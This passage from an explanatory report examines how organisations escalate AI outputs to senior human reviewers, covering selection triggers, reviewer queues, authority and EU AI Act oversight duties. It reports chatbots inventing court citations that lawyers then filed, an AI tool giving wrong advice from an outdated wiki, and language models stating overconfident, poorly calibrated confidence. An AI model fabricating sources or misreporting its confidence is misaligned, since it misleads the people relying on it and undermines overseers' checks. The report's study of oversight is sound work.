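The organisation can give the senior reviewer the AI's output, the original request and all the evidence, and withhold only the first reviewer's verdict and reasons. Song found no clear evidence that hiding the request helps. GPT-5.4 did about equally well with or without the request. The Gemini models scored slightly better without it, but Song did not test whether those differences could be due to chance.

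Outside knowledge can also matter. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other companies' models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist when it did. A short note from someone familiar with the tool could have prevented them.

One compromise is to review the case in two steps. The senior reviewer first studies the evidence and records a verdict. The organisation then reveals the first reviewer's verdict and notes, and the senior reviewer may change the decision but must explain why. The senior reviewer still gets the useful information, and the organisation has a record of what they thought before seeing it, which the FBI did not have for Massey. If the correct answers later become known, the organisation can check both of the senior reviewer's verdicts against them to find out whether seeing the first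 reviewer's opinion corrected more mistakes than it caused.

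## Selection: which cases reach the senior reviewer

A senior reviewer can't correct a faulty output that stays at the first tier, even if the reviewer is skilled and independent and has enough time and the full file. In the example of 1,000 AI answers, the first tier passes 840, of which 30 are wrong.

### The limit set by the first tier

When the senior reviewer sees only flagged cases, the organisation catches a fault only if both tiers recognise it. Its overall sensitivity is therefore the first tier's sensitivity multiplied by the senior's sensitivity on flagged cases. In the example that is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Even a perfect senior reviewer couldn't raise it above the first tier's 70%.

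False-alarm rates multiply in the same way, but here the organisation benefits. The first tier flags 10% of the right answers and the senior upholds 10% of those flags, so the organisation withholds only 1% of right answers. A third tier as skilled as the senior would cut the number of right answers withheld from 9 to about 1, but would also cut the number of wrong answers caught from 63 to about 57.

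This affects where an organisation should spend its training budget. A perfect senior reviewer would catch 70 wrong answers, 7 more than the present one. Raising the first tier's sensitivity from 70% to 80% would bring the total to 72, even with the present senior reviewer.

A good senior reviewer can still help indirectly, by allowing the first tier to flag more freely. Suppose the first-tier reviewers flag anything slightly odd, catching 90 of the 100 wrong answers but also flagging 270 of the 900 right ones. Without a senior reviewer, this would produce 280 mistakes. If the senior reviewer is still 90% accurate, the organisation catches 81 wrong answers and withholds 27 right ones. The total is still 46 mistakes, but far fewer of them are wrong answers released. However, the senior reviewer now has 360 cases to review instead of 160.

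### Reviewers in series and in parallel

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied a similar problem in organisations that choose between projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher office approve it. In a polyarchy, either of two offices can approve a project, and anything one turns down goes to the other. If each office approves a project with probability *p*, it goes ahead with probability *p*² in a hierarchy and 1 − (1 − *p*)² in a polyarchy. Because both offices make mistakes, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

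The same formulas apply to checking AI answers if *p* is the probability that a reviewer flags an answer. The table assumes that every reviewer has the first tier's 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that their errors are unrelated.

| When the organisation withholds an answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers withheld | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 70 | 90 | 120 |
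| Both of two reviewers flag it (series) | 49 | 9 | 60 |
| Either of two reviewers flags it (parallel) | 91 | 171 | 180 |
| Both members of either of two pairs flag it | 74 | 18 | 44 |

The series and parallel rules differ only when the two reviewers disagree. As Sah and Stiglitz explain in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the choice between them depends on how the organisation should handle split decisions. In the example, the reviewers would split on 42 wrong answers and 162 right ones. Withholding all of these does less harm than releasing them if releasing a wrong answer is more than 162/42, or about 3.9, times as harmful as withholding a right one.

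If the first tier escalates only the answers it flags, it takes two people to withhold an answer but only one to release it. Under a sign-off rule, a senior person checks what the first tier has approved, so it takes two people to release an answer and only one to withhold it. Organisations that worry most about missed faults should prefer sign-off, but it takes more of the senior reviewer's time, because they would have to read the 840 unflagged answers instead of the 160 flagged ones.

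The last row of the table combines the two arrangements. Four ordinary reviewers, working in two pairs, make slightly fewer mistakes than a first tier backed by the skilled senior (44 against 46), and they catch more wrong answers. Sah and Stiglitz show that by repeating such combinations an organisation could come arbitrarily close to perfect decisions, provided its reviewers do better than chance. The amount of reviewing required prevents this. The two pairs would carry out about 2,200 reviews, compared with 1,160 for one pair. Correlated errors would also limit the improvement, since no arrangement of reviewers can find a fault that all of them miss.

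### The first reviewer's doubt

Most organisations can't have a senior reviewer check everything, so they need a way to pick out the cases most likely to be wrong. Often the first reviewer escalates the cases they feel unsure about, which works only if reviewers feel less sure when they are wrong.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that doctors don't generally seek more consultations when cases are harder. In a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, 118 general physicians diagnosed four written cases. They were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. According to *Bold and Wrong*, an article about the study, the physicians wanted more reference material for the harder cases but generally did not ask for more tests or consultations.

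Trainee doctors were not much better at knowing when they needed help. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, hospital residents wanted to consult another resource on 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. If those requests triggered escalation, nearly two-thirds of all cases would go to a senior doctor, but about a third of the wrong diagnoses would not reach one. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Participants' average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on a case that 70% of them got right, and 6.3 on a case that only 35% got right.

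People who read images or slides seem to have more useful doubts. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, doctors who were highly confident about whether a spot on the face was melanoma were right 76% to 80% of the time, whatever their level of experience. Leaving laboratory policy aside, the 115 breast pathologists studied by Elmore and colleagues wanted second opinions on 66% of atypia cases but only 20% of invasive cancers. They also made the most errors on atypia cases.

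Piepkorn and colleagues compared several triggers on the same skin samples.

| Samples that got a second opinion | Rated too serious | Rated not serious enough | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| Those first read as invasive melanoma | 3.8% | 44.7% | 48.5% |
| Those on which the first reader wanted one | 4.3% | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| All | 3.1% | 41.7% | 44.8% |

The pathologists wanted a second opinion on 43% of their readings. Getting one for those readings reduced the error rate by 2.4 percentage points, about three-quarters of the improvement from getting one for every sample. Choosing 43% of samples at random would have produced less than half of the full improvement. The confidence intervals overlap, so the exact share is uncertain, but these pathologists seem to have wanted second opinions on cases where another reader could help.

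Escalating cases based on a diagnosis of invasive melanoma did not reduce errors overall. Only the most serious diagnoses reached later readers, who could downgrade them more easily than upgrade them.

The contrast with Meyer's physicians may arise because a pathologist can often see that a sample is on the border between two categories, while a physician who has not thought of the right disease may have nothing to feel unsure about. Similarly, a reviewer checking an AI's legal summary might hesitate over an ambiguous clause, but probably not over the absence of an important precedent.

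### Complaints from the people affected

Courts don't have to search for their own mistakes, because the losing party can bring a case to a higher court. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals are useful because litigants have information about whether the court got their case wrong. This also explains why disappointed litigants, rather than the higher court, have the right to start an appeal. The higher court needs to hear only some cases, so an appeals process may reduce mistakes more cheaply than improving every trial would.

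An example shows how much this kind of selection can achieve. Suppose that winning an appeal is worth $1,000 to the party who lost, appealing costs $200, and the higher court reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. Someone who should have won can expect to gain $600 by appealing, while someone who deserved to lose can expect to lose $100. If the losing parties all know whether they should have won, only those who should have will appeal, and every reversal will correct an error. If the court instead reviewed all of 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, it would reverse 40 wrong decisions and 95 right ones.

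Shavell's model assumes that the higher court judges only what happened at trial and infers nothing from the appeal itself. The legal scholar Edward Schwartz criticised this assumption, but Shavell did not think the criticism was a serious problem (*Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, 1996). The assumption matters in the example because if the judges reasoned that only wronged people appeal, they would reverse every decision, and then everyone would have a reason to appeal.

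In practice, litigants are often wrong about their chances or have other reasons to appeal. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, reports that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. He suggests letting litigants choose a cheaper preliminary review, in which the higher court decides whether a full appeal is worthwhile. In his numerical example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The preliminary review shows whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. It is then best to do nothing if the initial chance of reversal is below about 23%, to start with a preliminary review if it is between 23% and 69%, and to go straight to a full appeal if it is higher. An organisation that checks AI outputs could sort complaints in the same way, giving most of them a quick look before committing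 a senior reviewer to an hour's work.

Many AI errors draw no complaint, though. To complain, a person must know that the AI produced something, recognise that it was wrong, and have a reason to object. Someone who asks a chatbot for the right dose of a medicine usually doesn't know it, so they may not recognise a wrong answer. If an AI system wrongly clears a patient's scan, the patient goes home reassured. When an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may not know that it was involved or how it rated the other candidates.

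Complaints may also reveal only one kind of error. If an AI system handles insurance claims, people will challenge wrongful refusals, but few will challenge wrongful payments. Escalation will then correct only the refusals. The complaints will also make the system look too strict, even if it is too generous.

### Disagreement between reviewers

Another trigger for escalation is disagreement between two first-tier reviewers. It works even when nobody complains or feels doubt, but every case needs two reviews. AI models can supply extra opinions cheaply, and *Beyond accuracy* gives some idea of how many errors this would expose.

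In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. The set-ups disagreed on the labels for 291 of the 1,199 questions with complete results. Under the default set-up, about 364 labels differed from those of human coders. Of these, 173 were among the 291 disputed questions. On the other 191, all eight set-ups gave the same label, which differed from the human coders' label.

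If disagreement had triggered escalation, a senior reviewer would have seen a quarter of the questions and just under half of the labels that differed from the human coding. That is much better than choosing questions at random, but more than half of the possible errors would have stayed at the first tier. The eight set-ups all used the same model, so their errors were probably highly correlated.

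### Random audits

A random audit can find errors that nobody suspects, but it is a very inefficient way to catch them. If the organisation sends the senior reviewer 10% of the 840 unflagged answers, the sample of 84 will contain about 3 of the 30 wrong ones. The reviewer has to read about 28 answers for each wrong one in the sample, compared with just over 2 for each wrong one among the flagged answers.

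Auditing a random sample of the answers the first tier passed is much more valuable as a measurement than as a way to catch errors. The flagged cases can show how many of the first tier's flags are false, but not how many faults it misses. Suppose the first tier catches 70 wrong answers and the senior reviewer finds 3 more in a 10% sample of those it passed. The organisation can then estimate that the first tier missed about 30 and that its sensitivity is about 70%. With a single audit, about nine times in ten, the sample will contain 1 to 5 wrong answers, giving an estimate of 10 to 50 missed. After ten batches of the same size, the combined estimate will usually be within about a third of the true figure.

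These calculations assume that the senior reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. A reviewer with 90% sensitivity would miss about a tenth of them, so the organisation would underestimate the problem. The audit also needs a strict standard, which the random reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals lacked.

Audited answers can also supply the unflagged cases that a blind review needs, if the organisation mixes them into the queue without labels.

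### A model's confidence

The AI system could decide what to escalate by sending up the outputs it is least confident in. *Beyond accuracy* tested such a rule, flagging any label to which GPT-4o gave a probability below 99%. Under the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of the labels, including about two-thirds of those that differed from the human coding. When GPT-4o was instructed to reason step by step before answering, the rule flagged 0.9% of the labels and under 2% of those that differed. Accuracy was about 69% in both cases.

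The method sometimes read the probability before the model had reached its final answer, so the figure may not have measured confidence in that answer. This may explain part of the problem. But an organisation that made the same mistake would have seen its review queue almost disappear, and could easily have taken this as good news.

Asking a model how confident it is may not help either. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested models that judged which of two AI answers people would prefer. It measured how often a model gave higher confidence to a correct verdict than to an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. On one set of questions, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence scored 55% and GPT-3.5-turbo's scored 50.5%. Both models were also overconfident.

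Jung and colleagues therefore designed a better measure of confidence and a method of deciding when to trust it. The method has three steps.

1. *Estimate confidence.* The model sees a few examples of one person's preferences and predicts which answer that person would choose. It does this for up to five simulated people. If the predictions point in different directions, confidence is low.
2. *Set a threshold.* The researchers take about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. They start with a very high confidence threshold and lower it gradually, checking how often the model disagrees with people on the comparisons above it. They stop before the disagreement rate could plausibly exceed a chosen limit.
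3. *Escalate.* The cheapest model judges each new comparison first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict, and a person can take over.

The word "plausibly" in the second step refers to a statistical test. Suppose the limit is 10% disagreement, and the researchers accept a 10% risk of setting the threshold too low. If 100 comparisons are above the threshold, it passes if the model disagrees with people on 5 of them but fails if it disagrees on 6, because a model with a true disagreement rate of 10% would disagree on 6 or fewer by chance about 12% of the time.

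The result is a mathematical guarantee that, with at least 90% probability, the system will agree with people on at least the target share of the comparisons it judges. The researchers tested this with 1,000 random divisions of their data. The table shows the results for real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement.

| Method | Comparisons judged | Tests that met the target |
|---|---|---|
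| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, with its confidence taken at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, with a threshold that ignores luck | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models with escalation | 63.2% | 91.0% |

In the last row, the two cheaper models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, made more than four-fifths of the verdicts. With a target of 80%, escalation cost about a fifth as much as having GPT-4-turbo judge everything. Replacing GPT-4-turbo with a weaker model reduced the share of comparisons the system judged from 78% to 68%, but agreement stayed at about 80%.

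The comparisons that the system declined to judge were also harder for people, who agreed with one another less often on them (82% against 90%). A single senior reviewer would settle those cases, but other people might well have decided differently.

The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, although the method works with any model. A more lasting limitation is that the method guarantees agreement with people, not truth. If most people prefer a fluent wrong answer to an awkward right one, the system can agree with them and still meet its target. The guarantee also applies only on average, so the cheapest model will still make some confident mistakes that are never escalated, but the method limits how common they are. That limit depends on new cases resembling the 500 in the calibration set, though it held in tests on answers from models not in that set.

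### Where to put the strongest reviewer

Sending every case to the cheapest model first makes sense if that model can identify the cases it should escalate. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* gives some evidence on the effect of a weak first tier. It arranges AI agents in three tiers, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. A higher tier can accept an escalated case or send it back.

The researchers removed agents from each tier and measured how safely the system responded to unethical or dangerous medical requests. Removing the first tier did the most harm and removing the third did the least. The comparison is unfair because the first tier had three agents and the third had one. Two AI models graded the responses, so the scores may not match those doctors would give.

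A second experiment varied which models worked at each tier. Putting the strongest models in the first tier and the weakest at the top was nearly as safe as using the strongest models everywhere. The usual arrangement, with the strongest at the top, was less safe.

The likely reason is that the first tier settles many cases alone. If it decides 80% of cases and the higher tiers decide 20%, one percentage point of extra accuracy at the first tier improves the overall result as much as four points at the higher tiers. A more skilled first tier may also be better at recognising which cases to escalate. But organisations usually give first-line checking to their least experienced staff.

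### When the queue is too long

However well a trigger works, the senior tier needs time to review what it sends up. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Software raises alerts, and junior analysts dismiss most of them and pass the rest to a senior analyst. Suppose the senior analyst can handle 10 cases an hour on average, and 8 an hour arrive. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

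1 / (capacity − arrivals),

which is 1/(10 − 8), or half an hour. If arrivals rise to 9.5 an hour, the average becomes 1/(10 − 9.5), or two hours. An increase of 19% in the number of cases makes each one take four times as long. At 9.9 an hour the average is ten hours, and at 10 or more the backlog keeps growing.

Delays rise so steeply because cases arrive irregularly. An analyst who is busy 80% of the time can catch up during quiet periods after a rush, but one who is busy 95% of the time has few of them. The formula assumes a single reviewer, random arrivals and handling times that follow an exponential distribution, so real queues will differ in detail. Even so, if a manager treats a senior analyst's spare time as waste, attackers may finish before anyone reads the alert.

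The senior reviewer's capacity also limits how freely the first tier can flag. If the 1,000 AI answers arrive over 20 hours, the original first tier sends up 8 an hour. The more cautious one, which catches 90 wrong answers instead of 70, sends up 18. A single senior reviewer who can handle 10 an hour would fall behind immediately at the higher rate. Disagreements between AI and human readers can also add to the load, because somebody has to arbitrate.

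Overloaded reviewers may spend less time on each case. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Their reviews got worse as their rank rose, apparently because they had less time.

Hiring more reviewers may not prevent a backlog for long. Naito argues that if the work of reviewing grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the work will eventually exceed the capacity. If the work grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays the backlog by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more, for example by limiting how much each person can submit. Naito's model has not been fitted to data, and it concerns institutions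 such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can use AI to submit more material. A company that runs its own AI system can simply produce fewer outputs until its reviewers catch up.

An organisation could also escalate the most suspicious outputs each day, up to the number its senior reviewers can handle properly. This keeps the queue short, but the number of escalated cases then depends on staffing instead of risk. If an update makes the AI system twice as likely to err, the senior reviewers will receive the same number of cases as before, and many of the extra errors will never reach them.

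## Authority: what rank adds when the judgement is no better

The fifth premise is authority, which determines whether anyone acts on a senior reviewer's verdict. To isolate its effect, suppose a senior reviewer has the same skill, case file and time as the first-tier reviewers and tends to make the same mistakes. Escalating cases to this person will not make the verdicts more accurate, but an organisation may still have good reasons to do it.

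### What authority can add

Authority can end a dispute. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether an AI system's change to a payment page is safe, and the change waits while they argue. A wrong decision costs £10,000 and each day of delay costs £1,000. A manager who decides at once but is right only half the time costs the company £5,000 on average. A committee that is right 80% of the time costs an average of £2,000 in wrong decisions plus £1,000 a day, so it is better only if it decides in less than three days. To find out whether managers do end disputes, the company could record how long disputes last and how often they are reopened. It should compare the managers with a coin toss or a vote, which also end disputes.

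A ruling can also make later decisions consistent. Suppose a shop's AI assistant handles refunds for late deliveries, and the policy is unclear about delays caused by snow. Each person who checks the assistant's answers has a 70% chance of reading the policy as the shop intended. Over 1,000 snow delays, spread among many reviewers, about 300 customers get the wrong answer. If a manager with the same 70% chance decides once for everyone, the expected number of wrong answers is still 300, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000.

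The shop now treats similar customers alike, and one mistake repeated 1,000 times is easier to notice and reverse than 300 scattered ones. But relying on a single ruling is also a bigger gamble. The shop could do better if the manager asked five reviewers and imposed the majority's reading, which would be right 84% of the time if their errors were unrelated. The shop could test whether the ruling made reviewers more consistent by giving several of them the same cases before and after it, but to test whether they became more accurate, it would need to compare their decisions with its intended policy.

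Some senior people have the power to stop something or spend money. An engineer who sees that a new release is blocking customers' payments can do little if only a director may withdraw it. The time between the first correct warning and the withdrawal would be a measure of how much the director's power helps. But junior staff can be given this power too. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker can pull a cord that stops the line if nobody fixes the problem in time. Similarly, if only a senior doctor may order an expensive scan to check an AI system's diagnosis, the scan may well correct a mistake, but it would do so whoever ordered it.

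People may also take more care if they expect someone to review their work. Some of the best evidence is an experiment with over 600 village road projects in Indonesia, which the economist Benjamin Olken reports in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but it told a random selection of villages that it would certainly audit theirs. Independent engineers then estimated what each road should have cost. The share of spending that was missing was 8 percentage points lower in the villages that had been told to expect an audit.

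Theft is deliberate, so the fear of an audit can prevent it. The same fear will reduce honest mistakes only if they come from carelessness. Expecting a review could also increase mistakes if first-tier reviewers assume that someone else will catch what they miss, as some nurses seem to do when two of them check a medicine. The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals can't show which effect is larger, because every judge faced the same chance of review. An organisation could test this by telling only some first-tier reviewers that a senior colleague will look at their work, then counting how many planted errors each group finds.

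### A signature on a court filing

Giving a reviewer authority can also make clear who is responsible for the result. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, so judges have had to deal with lawyers who signed filings without checking that the cited cases existed.

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a family blamed a hoverboard for a house fire. One of their lawyers, Rudwin Ayala, used his firm's AI tool to add case law to a motion, and eight of the nine cases the motion cited did not exist. Two other lawyers, T. Michael Morgan and Taly Goody, were also named on the motion, though neither had checked it. The federal court in Wyoming held that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry before signing. It fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case,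 and fined the other two $1,000 each.

In the Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a second lawyer's review introduced the errors in two motions. William Cranford drafted the motions. His colleague Matthew Reeves reviewed them, asked ChatGPT for more citations and inserted those without checking them. Cranford did not check the additions, and neither did William Lunsford, who led their practice group and whose name was also on the filings. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She thought a fine would be too weak, because fines and embarrassment had evidently not stopped other lawyers from doing the same.

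Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes and almost no legal judgement, so a trainee with access to a legal database could have prevented both failures. The extra names gave the courts more people to hold responsible but did not add any checking.

These cases don't show that making someone answerable is useless. If fear of punishment leads a supervising lawyer to remove an invented citation before filing, the judge never hears about it. Like Garrett's sample of exonerated prisoners, these cases include only known failures. A better test would compare the rate of invented citations in random samples of filings from before and after a court introduced heavier penalties.

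### How rank can make checking worse

Junior reviewers may defer to a senior colleague even when they have good reason to object. In an experiment that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, a stranger who said he was a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses. He told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to do so when a researcher stopped them (the pills were harmless).

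Rank and Jacobson got a very different result in 1977, when they used a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues. Sixteen of the 18 nurses did not comply. Junior staff therefore do not always defer, and they may be more willing to object when they know the subject and can discuss it with someone. A reviewer working alone on answers from an unfamiliar AI system has neither advantage.

When first-tier reviewers keep doubts to themselves, the checking can lose more than a skilled senior reviewer adds. Suppose the skilled senior in the example of 1,000 AI answers is brusque with people who raise false alarms, so the first-tier reviewers start flagging only the cases they are surest of. If they flag 50 wrong answers instead of 70, the senior will uphold about 45 instead of 63. The senior's accuracy may look as good as before, because the senior never sees the answers that weren't flagged.

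Escalation can also make a senior reviewer responsible for outputs without adding scrutiny. A department head who signs off 200 AI-written letters in an hour has 18 seconds for each. The junior reviewers may read less carefully because the head will see every letter, and the head may sign quickly because the juniors have already read them. The signature then makes the letters look better checked than they are. The organisation could detect this by planting errors in letters the juniors have approved and seeing how many the head finds.

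Finally, a senior reviewer can overrule a correct verdict. As in the appeals court example, a less accurate higher tier spoils more decisions than it corrects. Even an equally accurate one can reverse many decisions without improving accuracy overall. If two reviewers each judge 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly and their errors are unrelated, always following the senior reverses nearly a third of the decisions.

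### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

The dispute over Amazon's reported rule shows that outsiders can struggle to establish even whether a sign-off requirement exists. In March 2026, the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described an internal briefing note from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the technology of Amazon's online shop. The note was about a series of failures in the shop, whose website and app had recently gone down for nearly six hours.

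| | Leaked documents, as news outlets reported them | Amazon's public statements |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the failures | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were among the factors in a "trend of incidents" | Only one recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes | No such requirement exists |
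| The meeting | A "deep dive" into the failures, which Treadwell asked staff to attend although it was normally optional | A routine weekly meeting that reviewed several recent outages |
| Other safeguards | "Controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop | Updated internal guidance |

According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The phrase "controlled friction" comes from documents that CNBC obtained.

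Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. That would not rule out an older requirement, but Rogelberg reports a broader denial that junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes at all. The Financial Times paraphrased the sentence about sign-off instead of quoting it. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the paraphrase may have made a suggestion sound like a requirement, and the public evidence does not show which.

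Such a rule might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool. According to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer would have caught the mistake only by knowing that the wiki was out of date or by taking the time to check the advice. Amazon also admits that its systems let the error do more damage than they should have. Limiting how far a single mistake can spread would reduce the damage regardless of who made it or whether a reviewer noticed it.

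A sign-off rule could also reduce outages just by slowing engineers down so that they make fewer changes. To find out whether senior judgement helps, a company would have to count outages per change. It could randomly assign each AI-assisted change to either a senior engineer or a colleague of the author's rank. If both groups had the same number of outages per change, the benefit would come from having a second reader, not from seniority.

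### OpenAI's decision not to call the police

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violating its usage policy. According to the Associated Press article *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, the company said it had considered referring the account to Canadian police but decided that the account did not meet the threshold for referral.

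O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to a Canadian minister. According to the letter, an automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to involve the police. The company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for contacting the police required.

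About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The Next Web (2026) reports that some of the employees saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm and escalated a recommendation to report the conversations.

Who made the final decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 lawsuits filed in September 2026 by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled trained threat assessors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the head of that team had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. British Columbia's government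 has also sued, asserting that one phone call could have prevented the shooting, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026). The province's chief coroner has directed an inquest, according to the BC Coroners Service.

The shooting does not prove that the employees judged the risk better than their managers. Suppose that one in 500 users with similar conversations goes on to attack someone (an invented figure). A manager who never called the police would be right about 499 of every 500 users, and an employee who always wanted to call would usually be wrong. Calling could still be the better policy. Suppose also that a call would always prevent the attack, and that preventing an attack does *k* times as much good as a needless police visit does harm. The company should then call whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). When *k* is 1,000, the threshold is about one in 1,000. A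 one-in-500 chance is above it, so the company should report all 500 users.

The employees and managers may therefore have agreed about the danger but disagreed about how much danger justifies a call. The answer depends partly on values, such as how much privacy users should have. Leaders can reasonably claim the authority to decide this for the whole company, because otherwise the outcome would depend on which reviewer read the conversation.

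O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of planned violence. Under the new criteria, it would refer the same account. The change suggests that the old threshold was too strict, but not that anyone applied it wrongly. Bond reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community for the failure to alert the police.

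To judge the two tiers fairly, independent experts would need to review every case from that period in which employees recommended a referral, including those where nothing happened afterwards. They would see only what the company knew at the time, not how each case ended. They could then assess whether the managers' refusals were reasonable under the threshold in force, and separately whether that threshold was sensible.

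Whoever was right, the episode shows why the authority premise matters. If the employees judged the risk correctly, their judgement could have no effect while someone else decided whether to call. A company could instead have its leaders set the criteria in advance and let trained assessors make urgent calls themselves. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes sending serious cases for a deeper investigation with structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult ones, but does not state who makes the final decision.

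### What the law requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for designing an AI system and for choosing the people who oversee it. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to build them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override outputs and stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority, and to give them the "necessary support", according to the European Commission. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants' CVs and scoring people's credit, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page.

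Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Neither person has to outrank the other, so the rule resembles blind verification of fingerprints more than a chain of command.

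None of these duties applies yet. They would have applied to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed that date to December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline explains. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

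Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. A company can't avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every output, because EU regulators' guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". The British regulator's draft guidance is similar.

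An inspector can check an overseer's authority fairly easily by reading the job description and looking for decisions the overseer has changed. But a record of changed decisions does not demonstrate competence, since an overseer who changed decisions at random would also have one. Training certificates are also weak evidence, since journal reviewers who had taken a relevant course did no better than the rest. An employer that uses AI to sort CVs could give an inspector better evidence by testing whether its overseers catch planted errors.

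## Senior reviewers facing AI errors and correct AI findings

A senior reviewer with the final say on an AI system's output can err by letting a mistake stand or by overruling the AI when it is right. A fair test has to include both errors, because making reviewers more sceptical may reduce the first and increase the second. A radiologist who dismissed every AI warning would never act on a false one, but would miss every cancer that only the AI had noticed.

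### Teachers checking an AI's marks

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The mark was always wrong, because the student had either got four of five answers right and deserved 8, or got one right and deserved 2. A list showed the teachers which answers were correct. The researchers told about half of the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told the rest that an AI system had.

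When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with about 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference, but that estimate was imprecise (−0.63 to 0.41).

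The label affected the teachers' marking less than the wrong mark itself did. A teacher who ignored the 5 and counted the correct answers would have reached the fair mark. Even when the harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' marks ended up almost half as far from the fair mark as the suggested mark was.

The teachers had taught for 20 years on average, and the effect of the label did not vary significantly with their experience. The effect seemed larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but some of the confidence intervals overlap, so those differences may be due to chance. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI seemed competent and accountable. This explanation is weak, because the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when its mark was harsh.

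### Does experience protect against AI errors?

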